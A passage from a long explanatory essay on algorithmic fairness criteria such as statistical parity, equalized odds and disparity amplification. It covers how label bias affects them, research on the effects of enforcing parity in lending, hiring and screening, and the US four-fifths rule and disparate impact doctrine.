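which means that p must be above 0.5. The hospital happens to use the same cutoff because of costs, and so treats a smaller share of the minority.

To achieve parity, the hospital could treat more minority patients and fewer majority patients. A minority patient with p = 0.3 would then get the drug and expect to lose 0.56 instead of 0.40. A majority patient with p = 0.7 would go without it and lose 0.40 instead of an expected 0.24. Each would be worse off by 0.16. Philosophers call this "levelling down", which means reaching equality by making people worse off without helping anyone.

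The result depends on the hospital's cutoff. If it treated only patients with p above 0.8 to save money, a minority patient with p = 0.6 would gain from treatment, and a move towards parity could help the minority at first. The hospital can't tell from selection rates alone when further moves would start to harm the minority.

*A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs* (2022) lists alternatives to equality that avoid levelling down. A decision-maker can maximize the benefit of the worst-off group (maximin), give extra weight to the worse-off when adding up benefits (prioritarianism), or try to bring every group up to an acceptable minimum (sufficientarianism). In the cancer example, maximin would require the hospital to treat the patients who can expect to gain. In the flood example, sufficientarianism would support sending some drones to the suburbs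 without requiring equal rescue rates.

Heidari and colleagues tried maximin, which maximizes the benefit of the worst-off group, on crime data from 1,994 American communities. The maximin model did much better for that group than a model that kept prediction errors balanced. The researchers invented the formulas for benefit, so the experiment illustrates what can go wrong but does not measure how often.

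In *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, published three years after their counterexamples, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024) separate the ideal distribution of benefits among individuals from the distribution of failures to reach it. They think group criteria should address only the failures, so if a system gave every individual exactly what the ideal requires, a group criterion would have nothing left to check.

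This explains both their earlier cases. When doctors can identify every sick child, each child gets the right treatment, so there are no failures to share out and no reason to compare treatment rates. In the flood, the ideal is to rescue everyone, but the drones cannot do that. A policy of saving as many lives as possible leaves most of the failures in the suburbs, and parity is a way of sharing them out.

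Whether statistical parity is the right test for hiring or college admissions depends on who ought to be selected. If the ideal is to select everyone who is qualified now, the mistakes are the qualified people who are rejected, and the natural test is whether error rates are equal across groups. But suppose the ideal is to select everyone who would have been qualified in a just society. If the groups have equal potential, a decision-maker who makes mistakes equally often in each group will also select from each at the same rate, as statistical parity requires.

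## The view that records are partly biased, and whether the amount can be known

Someone who wants to select currently qualified people has to decide how far to trust the records. Yeom and Tschantz think that neither "we're all equal" (WAE) nor "what you see is what you get" (WYSIWYG) is likely to be true in practice. They think part of a recorded gap may be real and part may be measurement bias. To make this position precise, they first restate the 2016 framework in ordinary probability.

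As before, A is a person's group, Y the record and D the decision. Let Y′ be the construct, such as whether the person is truly qualified. WAE then means that Y′ is independent of A, so knowing someone's group doesn't help predict whether they are qualified. WYSIWYG means that Y′ = Y for everyone. This version is easier to work with because it doesn't require calculating group skew, but it leaves out the 2016 paper's account of fairness between individuals.

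### Disparity amplification

Yeom and Tschantz hold that a real difference between groups can justify a difference of the same size in the decisions, and no more. A model amplifies disparity if

|P(D = 1 | A = 0) − P(D = 1 | A = 1)| > |P(Y′ = 1 | A = 0) − P(Y′ = 1 | A = 1)|

Suppose 600 people in group A and 500 in group B are truly qualified, so the construct gap is 0.10. Selecting 600 people from A and 500 from B keeps the gap the same, but selecting 600 and 400 amplifies it.

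A model can pass this test and still discriminate, because the test, like parity, doesn't check who within a group is selected. It also doesn't account for which group is favored.

A test for disparity amplification can also flag a model that seems fair. Hedden's coin predictor, for example, amplifies disparity if the construct is how the coin lands, because the two rooms have equal base rates but unequal selection rates. Yeom and Tschantz see amplification as a reason to investigate a model. They offer no method for removing it because they think that would only treat the symptom.

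For a construct measured on a scale, they multiply the earthmover distance between the groups by the steepest rate at which the chance of selection rises with the construct. If a college's chance of admitting someone rises by at most 0.05 per point of grit, and the groups are 2 points apart, any gap above 0.10 is amplification. A strict pass mark makes the rate infinite, so no gap counts as amplification. They fix this by rescaling the construct, for example by counting only whether someone's true grit is above the mark.

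### Which criterion each assumption supports

Yeom and Tschantz say that an assumption motivates a criterion if the criterion passes a two-part test:

- no model that meets the criterion amplifies disparity;
- every perfectly accurate model meets the criterion.

A criterion allows discrimination if it fails the first part, and rules out the best possible model if it fails the second. Accuracy is measured against the construct and averaged over the two groups, so a model cannot score well by being accurate only for the larger one.

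Parity passes the first part under any assumption, because its gap is zero and no construct gap can be smaller. Under WAE it also passes the second, because a perfectly accurate model has D = Y′, and since Y′ is independent of the group, D is too.

If WAE is false, parity has a price:

average accuracy under parity ≤ 1 − ½ × construct gap

Suppose a decision-maker selects a share s of each group, when a share a of group A and a share b of group B are qualified. At least |s − a| of the decisions about A and |s − b| of those about B must be wrong. These two error rates add up to at least |a − b|, the construct gap, so their average is at least half the gap. In the running example, if the records are true, the construct gap is 0.20 and accuracy under parity is at most 0.90.

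WYSIWYG motivates equalized odds. As shown earlier, the gap in decisions under equalized odds is the recorded gap multiplied by the difference between the true and false positive rates. That difference is at most 1 in size, so the gap in decisions cannot exceed the recorded gap, which under WYSIWYG is the real gap. A perfectly accurate model also satisfies equalized odds. If the records are wrong, though, the gap in decisions can exceed the real one, because a model can satisfy equalized odds by reproducing a recorded gap that isn't real.

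Predictive parity fails the first part whichever assumption is true. (Yeom and Tschantz use "predictive parity" to mean the more general condition, sufficiency.) Suppose an employer selects 750 people from A, of whom 525 are qualified, and 250 from B, of whom 175 are. In both groups, 70 percent of those selected and 30 percent of those rejected are qualified, so predictive parity holds. But the gap in selection rates is 0.50, while the gap in recorded qualification rates is 0.20. The employer could even select 99 percent of A and 1 percent of B and still satisfy predictive parity, if about 60 percent of those selected and 40 percent of those rejected were qualified in each group.

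These results explain why people who agree that a model shouldn't amplify disparity can still want different criteria. The results won't persuade someone who rejects that premise. A defender of a single threshold, for instance, would say that the employer's fault was using poor information about individuals, and that the size of the gap is only a result of that.

### When a fraction of the gap is real

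Under the α-hybrid assumption, the construct gap is α times the recorded gap, where α is between 0 and 1. WAE is the case α = 0. WYSIWYG implies α = 1, but α = 1 does not imply WYSIWYG, because α describes only the size of the gap. If 100 qualified people in each group were recorded as unqualified, and 100 unqualified people as qualified, α would still be 1.

The matching test is

gap in decisions ≤ α × recorded gap

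The condition passes both parts of Yeom and Tschantz's test almost by definition. If the real gap is α times the recorded one, a model that meets the condition cannot have a gap larger than the real one, and a perfectly accurate model has exactly the real gap.

With α = 0.5, the test allows a gap of 0.10 in the running example. The decision-maker could take 600 from A and 500 from B, or 550 and 450, or 500 and 400. The test treats these options equally because α doesn't specify which group's records are wrong.

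Suppose the true value of α is 0.5, with 600 people in A and 500 in B really qualified. A decision-maker who sets α too low, at 0, has to impose parity. Accuracy can then be at most 1 − ½ × 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.95, so at least 100 of the 2,000 decisions will be wrong. One who sets α too high, at 1, may select 600 and 400, which turns away 100 qualified people in B. Setting α too high doesn't force these mistakes, but a program trained on the biased records will tend to reproduce the recorded gap, so in practice it can do as much harm as setting α too low.

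The range from 0 to 1 is also too narrow, because it covers only records that are accurate or that exaggerate real differences. In the health-care study described earlier, the cost records showed only a small part of the difference in illness, so α would have to be above 1.

### Other positions in between

Zehlike, Hacker and Wiedemann (2017), in *Matching Code and Law*, move people's scores part of the way towards a common distribution. Their parameter θ (theta) runs in the opposite direction from α, with 0 for WYSIWYG and 1 for WAE. For a single score,

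new score = (1 − θ) × old score + θ × target score

The target is the average of the scores at that person's rank in every group, weighted by group size. Suppose A supplies three quarters of the applicants and B the rest, and the applicants at a certain rank score 76 in A and 64 in B. Their target is 73. With θ = 0.5, each score moves halfway to the target, so the new scores are 74.5 and 68.5.

This method resembles Feldman and colleagues' partial repair, but it can also adjust several scores together, which avoids the problem that arises when a college requires both high grades and high test scores. Zehlike and colleagues prove that with θ = 1 their method achieves parity with the smallest possible total of squared changes to the scores. They warn that it works poorly for small groups. It can also hurt a usually disadvantaged group that happens to do well, since a high θ pulls that group's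 scores down.

Setting θ to 1 − α would shrink the gap in average scores to the real part, though the gap at a particular cutoff might shrink by more or less. But Zehlike and colleagues call the choice of θ normative and suggest that a decision-maker could set it just high enough to meet the 80 percent rule. A θ chosen that way is not an estimate of how biased the scores are.

Conditional statistical parity divides the gap by its causes. It requires equal selection rates only among people who are alike in certain "legitimate" factors. If E stands for those factors,

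P(D = 1 | E = e, A = 0) = P(D = 1 | E = e, A = 1)

for every value e. *Auditing and Enforcing Conditional Fairness via Optimal Transport* (2024) credits the idea to Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) gives the example of detaining Black and white defendants at the same rate if they have the same number of prior convictions.

Suppose 800 people in A and 400 in B have relevant experience, and an employer selects 70 percent of experienced applicants and 20 percent of the rest, whatever their group. The employer takes 600 of the 1,000 people in A and 400 of the 1,000 in B. This satisfies conditional parity, and the whole gap of 0.20 comes from the difference in experience. In effect, the employer accepts WYSIWYG about experience and WAE about everything else.

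So how well the criterion works depends on the choice of factors. Hertweck and Heitz point out that, in the case of the bank clerks who favoured men, accepting men and women with the same credit history at the same rate would disadvantage women. Makhlouf and colleagues add that a decision-maker can game the criterion by choosing convenient factors, and recommend leaving the choice to experts in the field or in law.

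### Why the records can't supply α

All these proposals need information from outside the records. If 600 people in A and 400 in B have good records, the true numbers could be 600 and 600 (α = 0), 600 and 500 (α = 0.5), or 600 and 400 (α = 1), and the recorded counts would be the same in each case.

Records that include other features can sometimes narrow the possibilities. In *How to be fair?*, Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024) ask when equal true base rates and biased labels could together produce a given dataset. They call equal base rates "statistical parity" and instead use "We're All Equal" to mean that the outcome is unrelated to the group among people with the same features. They assume that the chance of a wrong label depends only on a person's group and true label. The argument below also requires qualified people to be more likely than unqualified people to have a good label.

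In one invented dataset, no man with only a bachelor's degree has a good label and every man with a doctorate has one. Random errors among men would have broken this pattern, so the men's labels must be right, and their true base rate is the recorded 71 percent. Among women, 27 percent have good labels, including two thirds of those with doctorates. Errors can therefore have hidden at most a third of the qualified women, so the women's true base rate is 41 percent or less and cannot equal the men's. In a second invented dataset, no group of people has labels that are nearly all good or all bad, and any shared base rate between 33 and 67 percent fits the data.

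The method assumes that errors are unrelated to features. It fails if, for example, supervisors underrate women in some departments but not in others. Favier and colleagues conclude that even when a dataset passes, many levels of bias remain possible, and choosing between them requires prior information or assumptions.

The kind of bias matters as well. Suppose 600 of 1,000 people in each group are qualified and every label is right, but half of the qualified people in B never entered the dataset. The dataset then has 300 qualified people out of 700 in B, or 43 percent. A perfectly accurate model would select 60 percent of A and 43 percent of B from this dataset, so forcing equal rates would overcorrect. Favier and colleagues use this effect to explain experiments by Wick and colleagues, in which methods that aim for parity recovered the fair result when the labels were biased but failed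 when the sample was biased.

More data with the same bias may not help. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) found that even when label bias against a disadvantaged group was fairly weak, adding the group's members to the training data could harm them, and leaving them out could be better.

### Checking the records against something better

The most direct way to estimate α is to check some of the records against a better measure, as the Florida researchers did when they compared speeding tickets with driving speed. Let r be the share of qualified people whom the records call qualified, and f the share of unqualified people whom they call qualified. Then

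true base rate = (recorded base rate − f) / (r − f)

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) notes that the Rogan-Gladen correction removes the bias exactly when the error rates are known.

Suppose that group A's records are accurate and that group B's never list an unqualified person as qualified. An employer tests 100 people in B who turn out to be qualified, and finds that the records had listed 80 of them as qualified. With r = 0.80, B's true base rate is 0.40/0.80 = 0.50, so α is 0.5. But a sample of 100 has a standard error of 0.04, so r could easily be between 0.72 and 0.88, and α between about 0.2 and 0.7. The sample must also be representative. If the employer tests only people who are easy to reach, and the records are more or less accurate for them than for others, the correction will be wrong.

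For a quality such as grit, no better measure may exist. Several recent methods look for signs of bias without one, but their results are weaker than an estimate of α. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) compares each area's pattern of crime reports with those of similar areas. An unusual pattern is a reason to investigate, but the paper warns that it is not an estimate of missing crime. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) searches for suspicious labels in images, and in one dataset found suspected error rates of 13.9 percent for one group and 27.2 percent for another. It treats these figures only as indicators and recommends using a small set of clean labels to confirm them.

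In *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, Coston (2026) tests whether a model predicts something it shouldn't, such as race, as well as it predicts acceptable measures of success. For a model of law school performance, those measures were first-year grades, overall grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed the test for gender but not for race. Coston regards a failure as inconclusive. This one calls for particular caution because about 93 percent of the people in the data were white, so even a model that knew nothing about an applicant could predict race with little error. Even a pass would not have shown that grades measure success equally well for every group.

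Other methods produce bounds but require stronger assumptions. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025) derives one from reports of harm. Suppose people who have suffered a harm report it at 5.5 times the average rate, and people who have not suffered it report it at half the average rate. If one group files 1.5 times as many reports as its size would predict, the harm must be at least 10 percentage points more common there than in some other group. The bound holds only if victims in every group are equally likely to report, which is often what is in dispute.

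*Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (2019) corrects biased labels by giving some examples more weight in training, but it also assumes how the biased labels relate to the true ones. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, use causal methods to separate the racial bias in the COMPAS records from the bias that models add to it. They acknowledge that reliable data exist on who gets arrested but not on who commits crimes. Their results give a reason to distrust both the records and the models, but can't establish what share of the recorded gap is real without data on offending.

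### Asking how much bias it would take

When nobody can measure the bias, an analyst can calculate how large it would have to be to change the conclusion. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) did this for COMPAS in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*. For simplicity, they assumed that the records were accurate for Black defendants but missed some white defendants who reoffended. The two groups' true reoffending rates would be equal if these missed reoffenders made up 12 percent of all white defendants.

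People can judge WAE in this form. It requires that about one in five white defendants with no recorded reoffence did reoffend, over and above any hidden offending by Black defendants. If the true figure were 6 percent of white defendants instead of 12, α would be 0.5.

Equal rates of reoffending would not show that COMPAS was fair, however. Of every 100 white defendants, 61 had no recorded reoffence, and the tool had rated about 14 of those high risk, a false positive rate of 23 percent. If 12 of the 61 were hidden reoffenders, whose offences went unrecorded, 49 did not reoffend. The true false positive rate would then be between 4 percent (2 in 49), if all 12 were among the 14 rated high risk, and 29 percent (14 in 49), if none were. Fogliato and colleagues found that the disparities between Black and white defendants would be larger than the recorded ones for most ways of distributing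 the hidden reoffenders.

In *The Fragility of Fairness*, Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) automated this kind of analysis and applied it to 14 standard datasets. In 69 percent of them, the outcome was measured by a questionable stand-in. Small amounts of bias were often enough to make a fairness check uninformative. In one case, with up to 5 percent of labels wrong and up to 5 percent of people missing, a model trained to satisfy equalized odds could have violated it by the maximum possible amount. Statistical parity was the most robust criterion and predictive parity the most fragile. Fawkes and colleagues also warn that unrealistic assumptions can make the results falsely reassuring, and they advise analysts to begin with as few assumptions as possible.

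Statistical parity is measured without the recorded outcomes, so bias in them doesn't affect it. *Access Denied* (2025) chose it for a case study of recidivism for this reason. Missing outcomes don't affect it either, whereas they limit *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) to placing bounds on a rule's accuracy. But measuring the gap between groups reliably doesn't settle how large it should be, which still depends on α.

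Yeom and Tschantz leave α to "social research and public dialogue". Research can narrow the range of defensible values. Public dialogue can't establish how many qualified people the records missed, but it can help decide which mistake to risk in the meantime. The employer who tested 100 people in B could defend any allowed gap from about 0.04 to 0.15. An employer that can train new recruits might choose a figure near the bottom of that range, to avoid turning away qualified people in B, while a hospital hiring surgeons might choose one near the top.

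## What happens when parity is enforced

An employer who worries about turning away qualified people in group B may decide to equalize selection rates between the groups. Whether this helps those people depends on which extra applicants the employer picks and what happens to them afterwards. Researchers have studied both questions mainly with models and simulated data, because employers seldom find out who was qualified.

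### Accuracy measured against biased records

Enforcing parity tends to reduce accuracy, which researchers usually measure by how often a model's decisions match the recorded outcomes. This measure is misleading if the records are biased. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 people in each group are qualified, but the records wrongly list 200 of the qualified people in group B as unqualified. A rule that selects exactly the qualified people matches the records in 1,800 of 2,000 cases, or 90 percent. A rule that copies the records scores 100 percent, although it rejects 200 qualified people. *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research* (2021) points out that when the records are wrong, "misclassifying" someone can be the correct decision.

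That doesn't mean parity always makes decisions more accurate. The employer still has to find the missing 200 among the 600 people in B whom the records call unqualified. Suppose the employer selects 200 of them, of whom h are qualified. The employer then selects 200 − h unqualified people and still rejects 200 − h qualified ones, so

mistakes = 2 × (200 − h)

Copying the records makes 200 mistakes, so parity is more accurate only if h is above 100. If the employer picks the extra people by lottery, h is about 67 and there are about 267 mistakes. So parity improves accuracy only if other information in the data helps identify the people the records missed.

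In *Unlocking Fairness*, Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019) used simulations to test whether a program can find such people. They generated some of their data and took the rest from the COMPAS records, treating the recorded reoffences as correct and removing some people to equalise base rates. They then added biased labels, trained programs on them, and checked the results against both the biased and unbiased labels. Their own method penalised a program during training by the square of the difference between the groups' average predicted probabilities.

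The programs that came close to parity were sometimes less accurate than an ordinary program when tested against the biased labels. They were more accurate when tested against the correct labels, and this advantage grew as the researchers added more label bias.

Wick and colleagues had built "we're all equal" (WAE) into these data, so they also tested parity on COMPAS data in which the base rates still differed. Parity reduced accuracy when label bias was low and improved it only when label bias was high. One would expect this if parity removes both the real and the false part of a gap.

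In another experiment, the researchers skewed the training data so that favourable outcomes were rarer among the protected group than they were for that group in the population. Two methods that equalized rates using the training data overcompensated and favoured the protected group. The method with the penalty avoided this because it compared predictions for the groups on a separate, unskewed sample, which did not need to include people's outcomes. Favier and colleagues described this sampling problem, and an employer can similarly avoid it by checking selection rates among actual applicants.

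*ABCFair* (2024) found the same reversal in a dataset on school performance that has both biased and unbiased labels. Moving towards parity and similar criteria reduced accuracy on the biased labels and raised it on the unbiased ones. The methods that looked best in the usual comparison did worse on the unbiased labels, so a company relying on that comparison could choose a worse method.

### Which constraint recovers the best rule

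In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) asked when a program trained on biased data under a fairness constraint would find the best rule for the true data. They assumed that this rule selects the same share of each group and is wrong equally often in each, which makes the true base rates equal. They also assumed that only group B's data are biased.

One kind of bias occurs when qualified members of B are missing from the data. Suppose the best rule is wrong about one person in four, so that of every 80 members of B it would select, 60 are qualified and 20 are not. If only a quarter of the qualified members enter the data, along with all of the unqualified, the data include 15 qualified and 20 unqualified people from these 80. A program that minimises errors on these data will reject all of them, because more are unqualified than qualified.

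Equal opportunity, which requires equal true positive rates, can prevent this. If the missing people are a random sample of the qualified, the best rule has the same true positive rate with or without them. A program that rejected everyone in B would have to reject everyone in A too, which would cause too many errors if A is large. Blum and Stangl prove that enforcing equal opportunity works, however severe the bias, if B is at most a quarter of the population and the best rule is wrong about fewer than a third of people.

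Statistical parity does worse here because the best rule violates it on the biased data, as in the earlier example of people missing from a dataset. Suppose half of the 1,000 people in each group are qualified, the best rule makes no mistakes, and half of B's qualified people are missing from the data. On that data, the most accurate rule that satisfies parity also selects 125 unqualified people from B. If an employer applies this rule to everyone, it selects 62.5 percent of B and 50 percent of A.

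Blum and Stangl's argument that parity fails doesn't carry over to bias in the labels, though they say parity fails there too. Changing a label doesn't change whom a rule selects, so the best rule still selects both groups at the same rate. Suppose 600 people in each group are qualified and a program can identify them, but 400 of the 600 in B, chosen at random, are wrongly labeled unqualified. Without a constraint, the program rejects everyone in B, because that produces 200 apparent errors, while selecting the 600 produces 400. Under parity, it could reject everyone in B only by also rejecting everyone in A, for a total of 800 apparent errors. Selecting the qualified 600 from each group still produces only 400, so the program finds the best rule.

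The table shows whether the best rule satisfies each criterion when one checks it on the biased data:

| Criterion | Qualified people missing from B | Qualified people in B mislabelled |
|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | Yes | Yes |
| Equalized odds | Yes | No |
| Statistical parity | No | Yes |

Equal opportunity is the safest choice of the three if nobody knows which kind of bias is present. But it relies on the errors being random among qualified people. If supervisors mislabel mainly those who went to poor schools, for example, the best rule may no longer have equal true positive rates on the biased data, though it would still satisfy parity.

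### Loans and later credit scores

A more accurate rule need not be better for the people it selects. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, modelled what happens to a group's credit scores after a bank makes its lending decisions. In their simulations, a borrower's score rises by 75 points after repayment and falls by 150 after a default, while people who get no loan keep their scores. If ρ is the chance of repayment, then

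expected change = 75ρ − 150(1 − ρ)

which is positive when ρ is above two thirds. The bank is stricter. If a default costs it four times what it earns from a repaid loan, it wants ρ to be above 0.8. Borrowers between these two levels would gain from a loan on average, but the bank would lose money on them.

Suppose a disadvantaged group has 1,000 members and the bank lends to the safest first:

| Chance of repaying | People | Expected change per borrower | Change in group's average after lending to this row and those above |
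|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 300 | +52.5 | +15.75 |
| 0.7 | 200 | +7.5 | +17.25 |
| 0.5 | 200 | −37.5 | +9.75 |
| 0.3 | 300 | −82.5 | −15.00 |

A bank that cares only about profit lends to 30 percent of the group. If parity raises the rate to 50 percent, the group's average score rises by more than it would without parity. At 70 percent the average still rises, but by less than it would without parity. At about 82 percent the average doesn't change, and above that it falls.

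Under parity, the bank chooses the common approval rate that earns the most from both groups together. If the disadvantaged group is small, losses on its loans barely affect the bank's total profit, so the bank keeps approving the larger group at nearly the rate it prefers and raises the smaller group's rate to match. Small disadvantaged groups are therefore the most likely to get too many loans they cannot repay.

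Liu and colleagues applied the model to 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, using a population that was 18 percent Black and 82 percent white. When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, parity lowered the Black group's average score, while equal opportunity and pure profit-seeking did not. When a default cost ten times what a repaid loan earned, parity no longer lowered that average, because the bank lent less to everyone.

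But equal opportunity isn't always better. Liu and colleagues found cases in which it lowers a group's average score while parity raises that score. Equal opportunity can also give a disadvantaged group fewer loans than a profit-seeking bank would. Parity never does this if the bank would otherwise approve a smaller share of that group than of the other.

The credit scores in this study are real, but the researchers assumed the changes of 75 and 150 points and did not observe a bank that used parity. They also counted only credit scores, so the results leave out borrowers' other gains and losses. The study is good evidence that parity can backfire, but not that it usually does.

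Parity is more likely to help when there is measurement bias. If the bank underestimates a group's scores, it lends to too few of its members, so raising the rate is more likely to reach people who can repay. Liu and colleagues also suggest that the bank could directly maximize the group's average score while limiting its own loss of profit. In the table, a bank that could afford the lost profit would lend to 50 percent of the group. In *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees*, Weber, Metevier and colleagues (2022) likewise object that parity and equal opportunity are static constraints, which can leave disadvantaged people worse off in the long term.

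### When workers respond to the rule

In *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, Coate and Loury (1993) studied workers who, unlike the borrowers in Liu and colleagues' model, change their behaviour in response to parity. In their model, workers decide whether to train for a better job, and training costs are distributed the same way in both groups. Employers cannot see who has trained, so they rely on an imperfect test and on what they believe about each group.

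The following numbers fit one of Coate and Loury's examples. Trained workers pass the test 60 percent of the time, untrained workers fail it 80 percent of the time, and all other results are unclear. Promotion is worth 1 unit to a worker, and training costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. An employer loses five times as much by promoting an untrained worker as it gains by promoting a trained one.

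Suppose employers think well of group A and promote its members even when the result is unclear. Training then raises a worker's chance of promotion from 20 to 100 percent, so the 80 percent of workers whose training costs less than 0.8 will train. Employers think less of group B and require a clear pass. Training raises the chance of promotion from 0 to 60 percent, so only 60 percent train. Employers are right about both groups, but only because workers respond to the standards they face. Employers promote 84 percent of A and 36 percent of B.

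In Coate and Loury's model, the government requires employers to promote both groups at the same rate. They found that this rule can lead to two kinds of equilibrium. In any equilibrium, employers' beliefs about workers match what the workers do. In the benign kind, employers come to hold the same beliefs about both groups and use the same standard for them. The government could then withdraw the rule without bringing back the old gap.

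In the other kind, which Coate and Loury call patronizing, employers still think B is less qualified and meet the requirement by lowering the standard for B. In the example, they promote three quarters of the B workers who fail the test. An untrained member of B then has an 80 percent chance of promotion, so training adds only 20 percentage points, and the share of B who train falls from 60 to 20 percent. Employers still satisfy parity exactly, because they promote 84 percent of each group.

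This outcome requires B to be a small group, less than about 6 percent of the workforce in the example. If B were larger, employers would find it cheaper to promote fewer people from A. Coate and Loury also prove that only the benign kind of outcome is possible if a higher standard always leads to fewer promotions once workers have adjusted. This is likely when employers can learn little from the test about who has trained, or when training is a poor investment for the average worker.

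Employers might reach an equilibrium with equal beliefs about both groups by coming to think less of A instead of better of B, which could leave both groups worse off. Coate and Loury suggest that rewarding workers directly for advancement would be more reliable than requiring employers to promote them, because workers would still have a reason to train.

### Levelling down

Parity can also do harm before anyone adjusts, as in the earlier example of the cancer drug. In *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023), Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues use patient data to show how equal screening rates can leave every group worse off. They estimated diabetes risk for 18,000 patients in an American health survey, using age, body mass index, and race or ethnicity. They assumed that the benefits of screening outweigh its drawbacks, such as time off work, only for patients whose risk is above 1.5 percent.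 By this standard, doctors should screen 93 percent of Asian, 90 percent of Hispanic, 88 percent of Black and 76 percent of White patients.

Suppose doctors instead screen the riskiest 85 percent of each group. Of every 1,000 patients in each group, 80 Asian, 50 Hispanic and 30 Black patients miss a screening that would probably have helped them. Among White patients, 90 per 1,000 get a screening whose drawbacks probably outweigh its benefits, so the change leaves some patients in every group worse off and none better off.

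This argument assumes there is enough screening for everyone who needs it. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues also simulated a city with a fixed budget for free rides to court, where Black residents live further from the courthouse and their rides cost more. The policy that got the most people to court added 730 appearances and gave Black residents about 30 percent of the rides. Parity, which in this city meant giving them half the rides, added 710 appearances, but some Black residents got rides they would not otherwise have had. The researchers think the right balance depends on what people value.

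Computer scientists also use "levelling down" for methods that make a model's accuracy more equal across groups by worsening its predictions for the better-served group, or for everyone. Lees, Balashankar and Subramanian (2019), in *What is Fair?*, warned that fairness constraints could reduce performance more in some groups than in others. Several evaluations in 2022 and 2023 found that group fairness methods did this.

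### Tests from 2025 and 2026

*Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) explains why this keeps happening with fair representation learning, the approach described earlier of removing group information from the features. The paper proves that when the test data resemble the training data, removing group information that an ordinary model would have used also removes something useful for prediction. An ordinary model uses group information only if it helps predict the labels, so removing it makes those predictions worse.

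They then trained models 660 times on chest X-rays and images of skin and eyes. When the training and test data were alike, the method never clearly improved accuracy for either group and often reduced it.

The researchers also added bias to one group's training data and tested the models on the original data. The method helped that group when the bias came from altered images and the model could easily recognise the group from an image. It helped little when the researchers had removed some of the group's cases or changed their labels. When the group was hard to recognise from an image, accuracy fell substantially for both groups, possibly because the method removed signs of disease along with signs of the group.

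The result for changed labels seems to conflict with Wick and colleagues' finding that parity helps when labels are biased, but the two studies used different data. Wick and colleagues made the true base rates equal, whereas Jones and colleagues used the medical data as they were. The methods also differ, since a penalty on the gap between predictions does not require a model to discard information about the group.

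Smola and Smola's 2026 comparison, described earlier, also suggests that the method used to enforce parity affects accuracy, so an organisation that loses a lot of accuracy after adopting parity may be able to recover some of it by switching methods.

### Which findings depend on the assumptions

The gains in accuracy from enforcing parity depend on WAE, the assumption that all groups are equal, or at least on the real gap between groups being small compared with the bias. Even if WAE is true, the sample must not be missing qualified people from one group, and the features must help identify the qualified people whom the records missed.

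The screening example assumes "what you see is what you get" (WYSIWYG), because it treats the risk estimates as accurate. If the survey had missed more cases of diabetes among White patients, some of the extra 90 might benefit from screening. The theorem by Jones and colleagues holds under either assumption, but the loss of accuracy it predicts is harmful only if the labels in the test data are right.

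In Liu and colleagues' model, parity can harm a group only if the "we're all equal" assumption (WAE) is false. Suppose two groups have the same chances of repaying, but the bank underrates one of them while still ranking its members correctly. Parity then raises that group's approval rate no higher than the rate a profit-seeking bank would choose for the other group. In the model, lending at that rate does not lower the group's average score.

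The patronizing equilibrium can arise even when the groups start out equal and the test is equally accurate for both, so equal potential is not enough to rule it out. A supporter of parity would have to show that the conditions for it are absent, for example because workers have other reasons to train or because the group is too large for employers to meet the rule just by lowering the standard for its members.

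## How the law treats unequal selection rates

U.S. federal law prohibits employers from lowering the passing score for one racial group. It doesn't require them to select every group at the same rate, but unequal rates can be the basis of a lawsuit in which the employer has to justify how it chose.

### The four-fifths rule

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces federal laws against job discrimination. In 1978 it and three other federal bodies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which set out how employers should check their hiring tests. Under these guidelines, federal agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of "adverse impact" if it is less than four fifths of the highest group's rate.

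In the running example, an employer who follows the records has a ratio of about 0.67. This is below 0.8, so the agencies would generally treat it as evidence of adverse impact on group B.

The rule has exceptions in both directions. Suppose the employer had selected 600 people from A and 540 from B. The ratio of 0.90 would pass, but the gap of 6 points is about 2.7 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The agencies could still find adverse impact if they thought the gap was large enough to matter in practice.

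They may also excuse a low ratio when only a handful of people applied, or when a recruitment drive changed who applied. If a drive brought in 500 more applicants from B and the employer selected 100 of them, the employer would hire more people from B, but B's selection rate would fall to 33 percent and the ratio to 0.56.

Hertweck and colleagues describe the rule as statistical parity with some leeway. They cite Raghavan and colleagues, who found that companies selling hiring algorithms treat this rule of thumb as a hard limit.

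### From a disparity to a verdict

The Guidelines build on Griggs v. Duke Power Co., a 1971 case about a company that required a high school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test for its better jobs. These requirements excluded Black workers more often than white ones. The U.S. Supreme Court noted that white employees hired before the diploma rule had continued to do those jobs satisfactorily. It held the requirements unlawful even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. Lawyers call this kind of liability "disparate impact" liability.

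Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act in 1991. Under the current text, which is in the part of the U.S. Code called *The Public Health and Welfare*, a case has three steps:

1. The person suing shows that a particular practice causes a disparity. If nobody can separate the parts of a selection process, the whole process counts as one practice, which could matter for a program that combines hundreds of features.
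2. The employer shows that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the person suing can still win by identifying an alternative practice with less disparate impact that the employer refuses to adopt.

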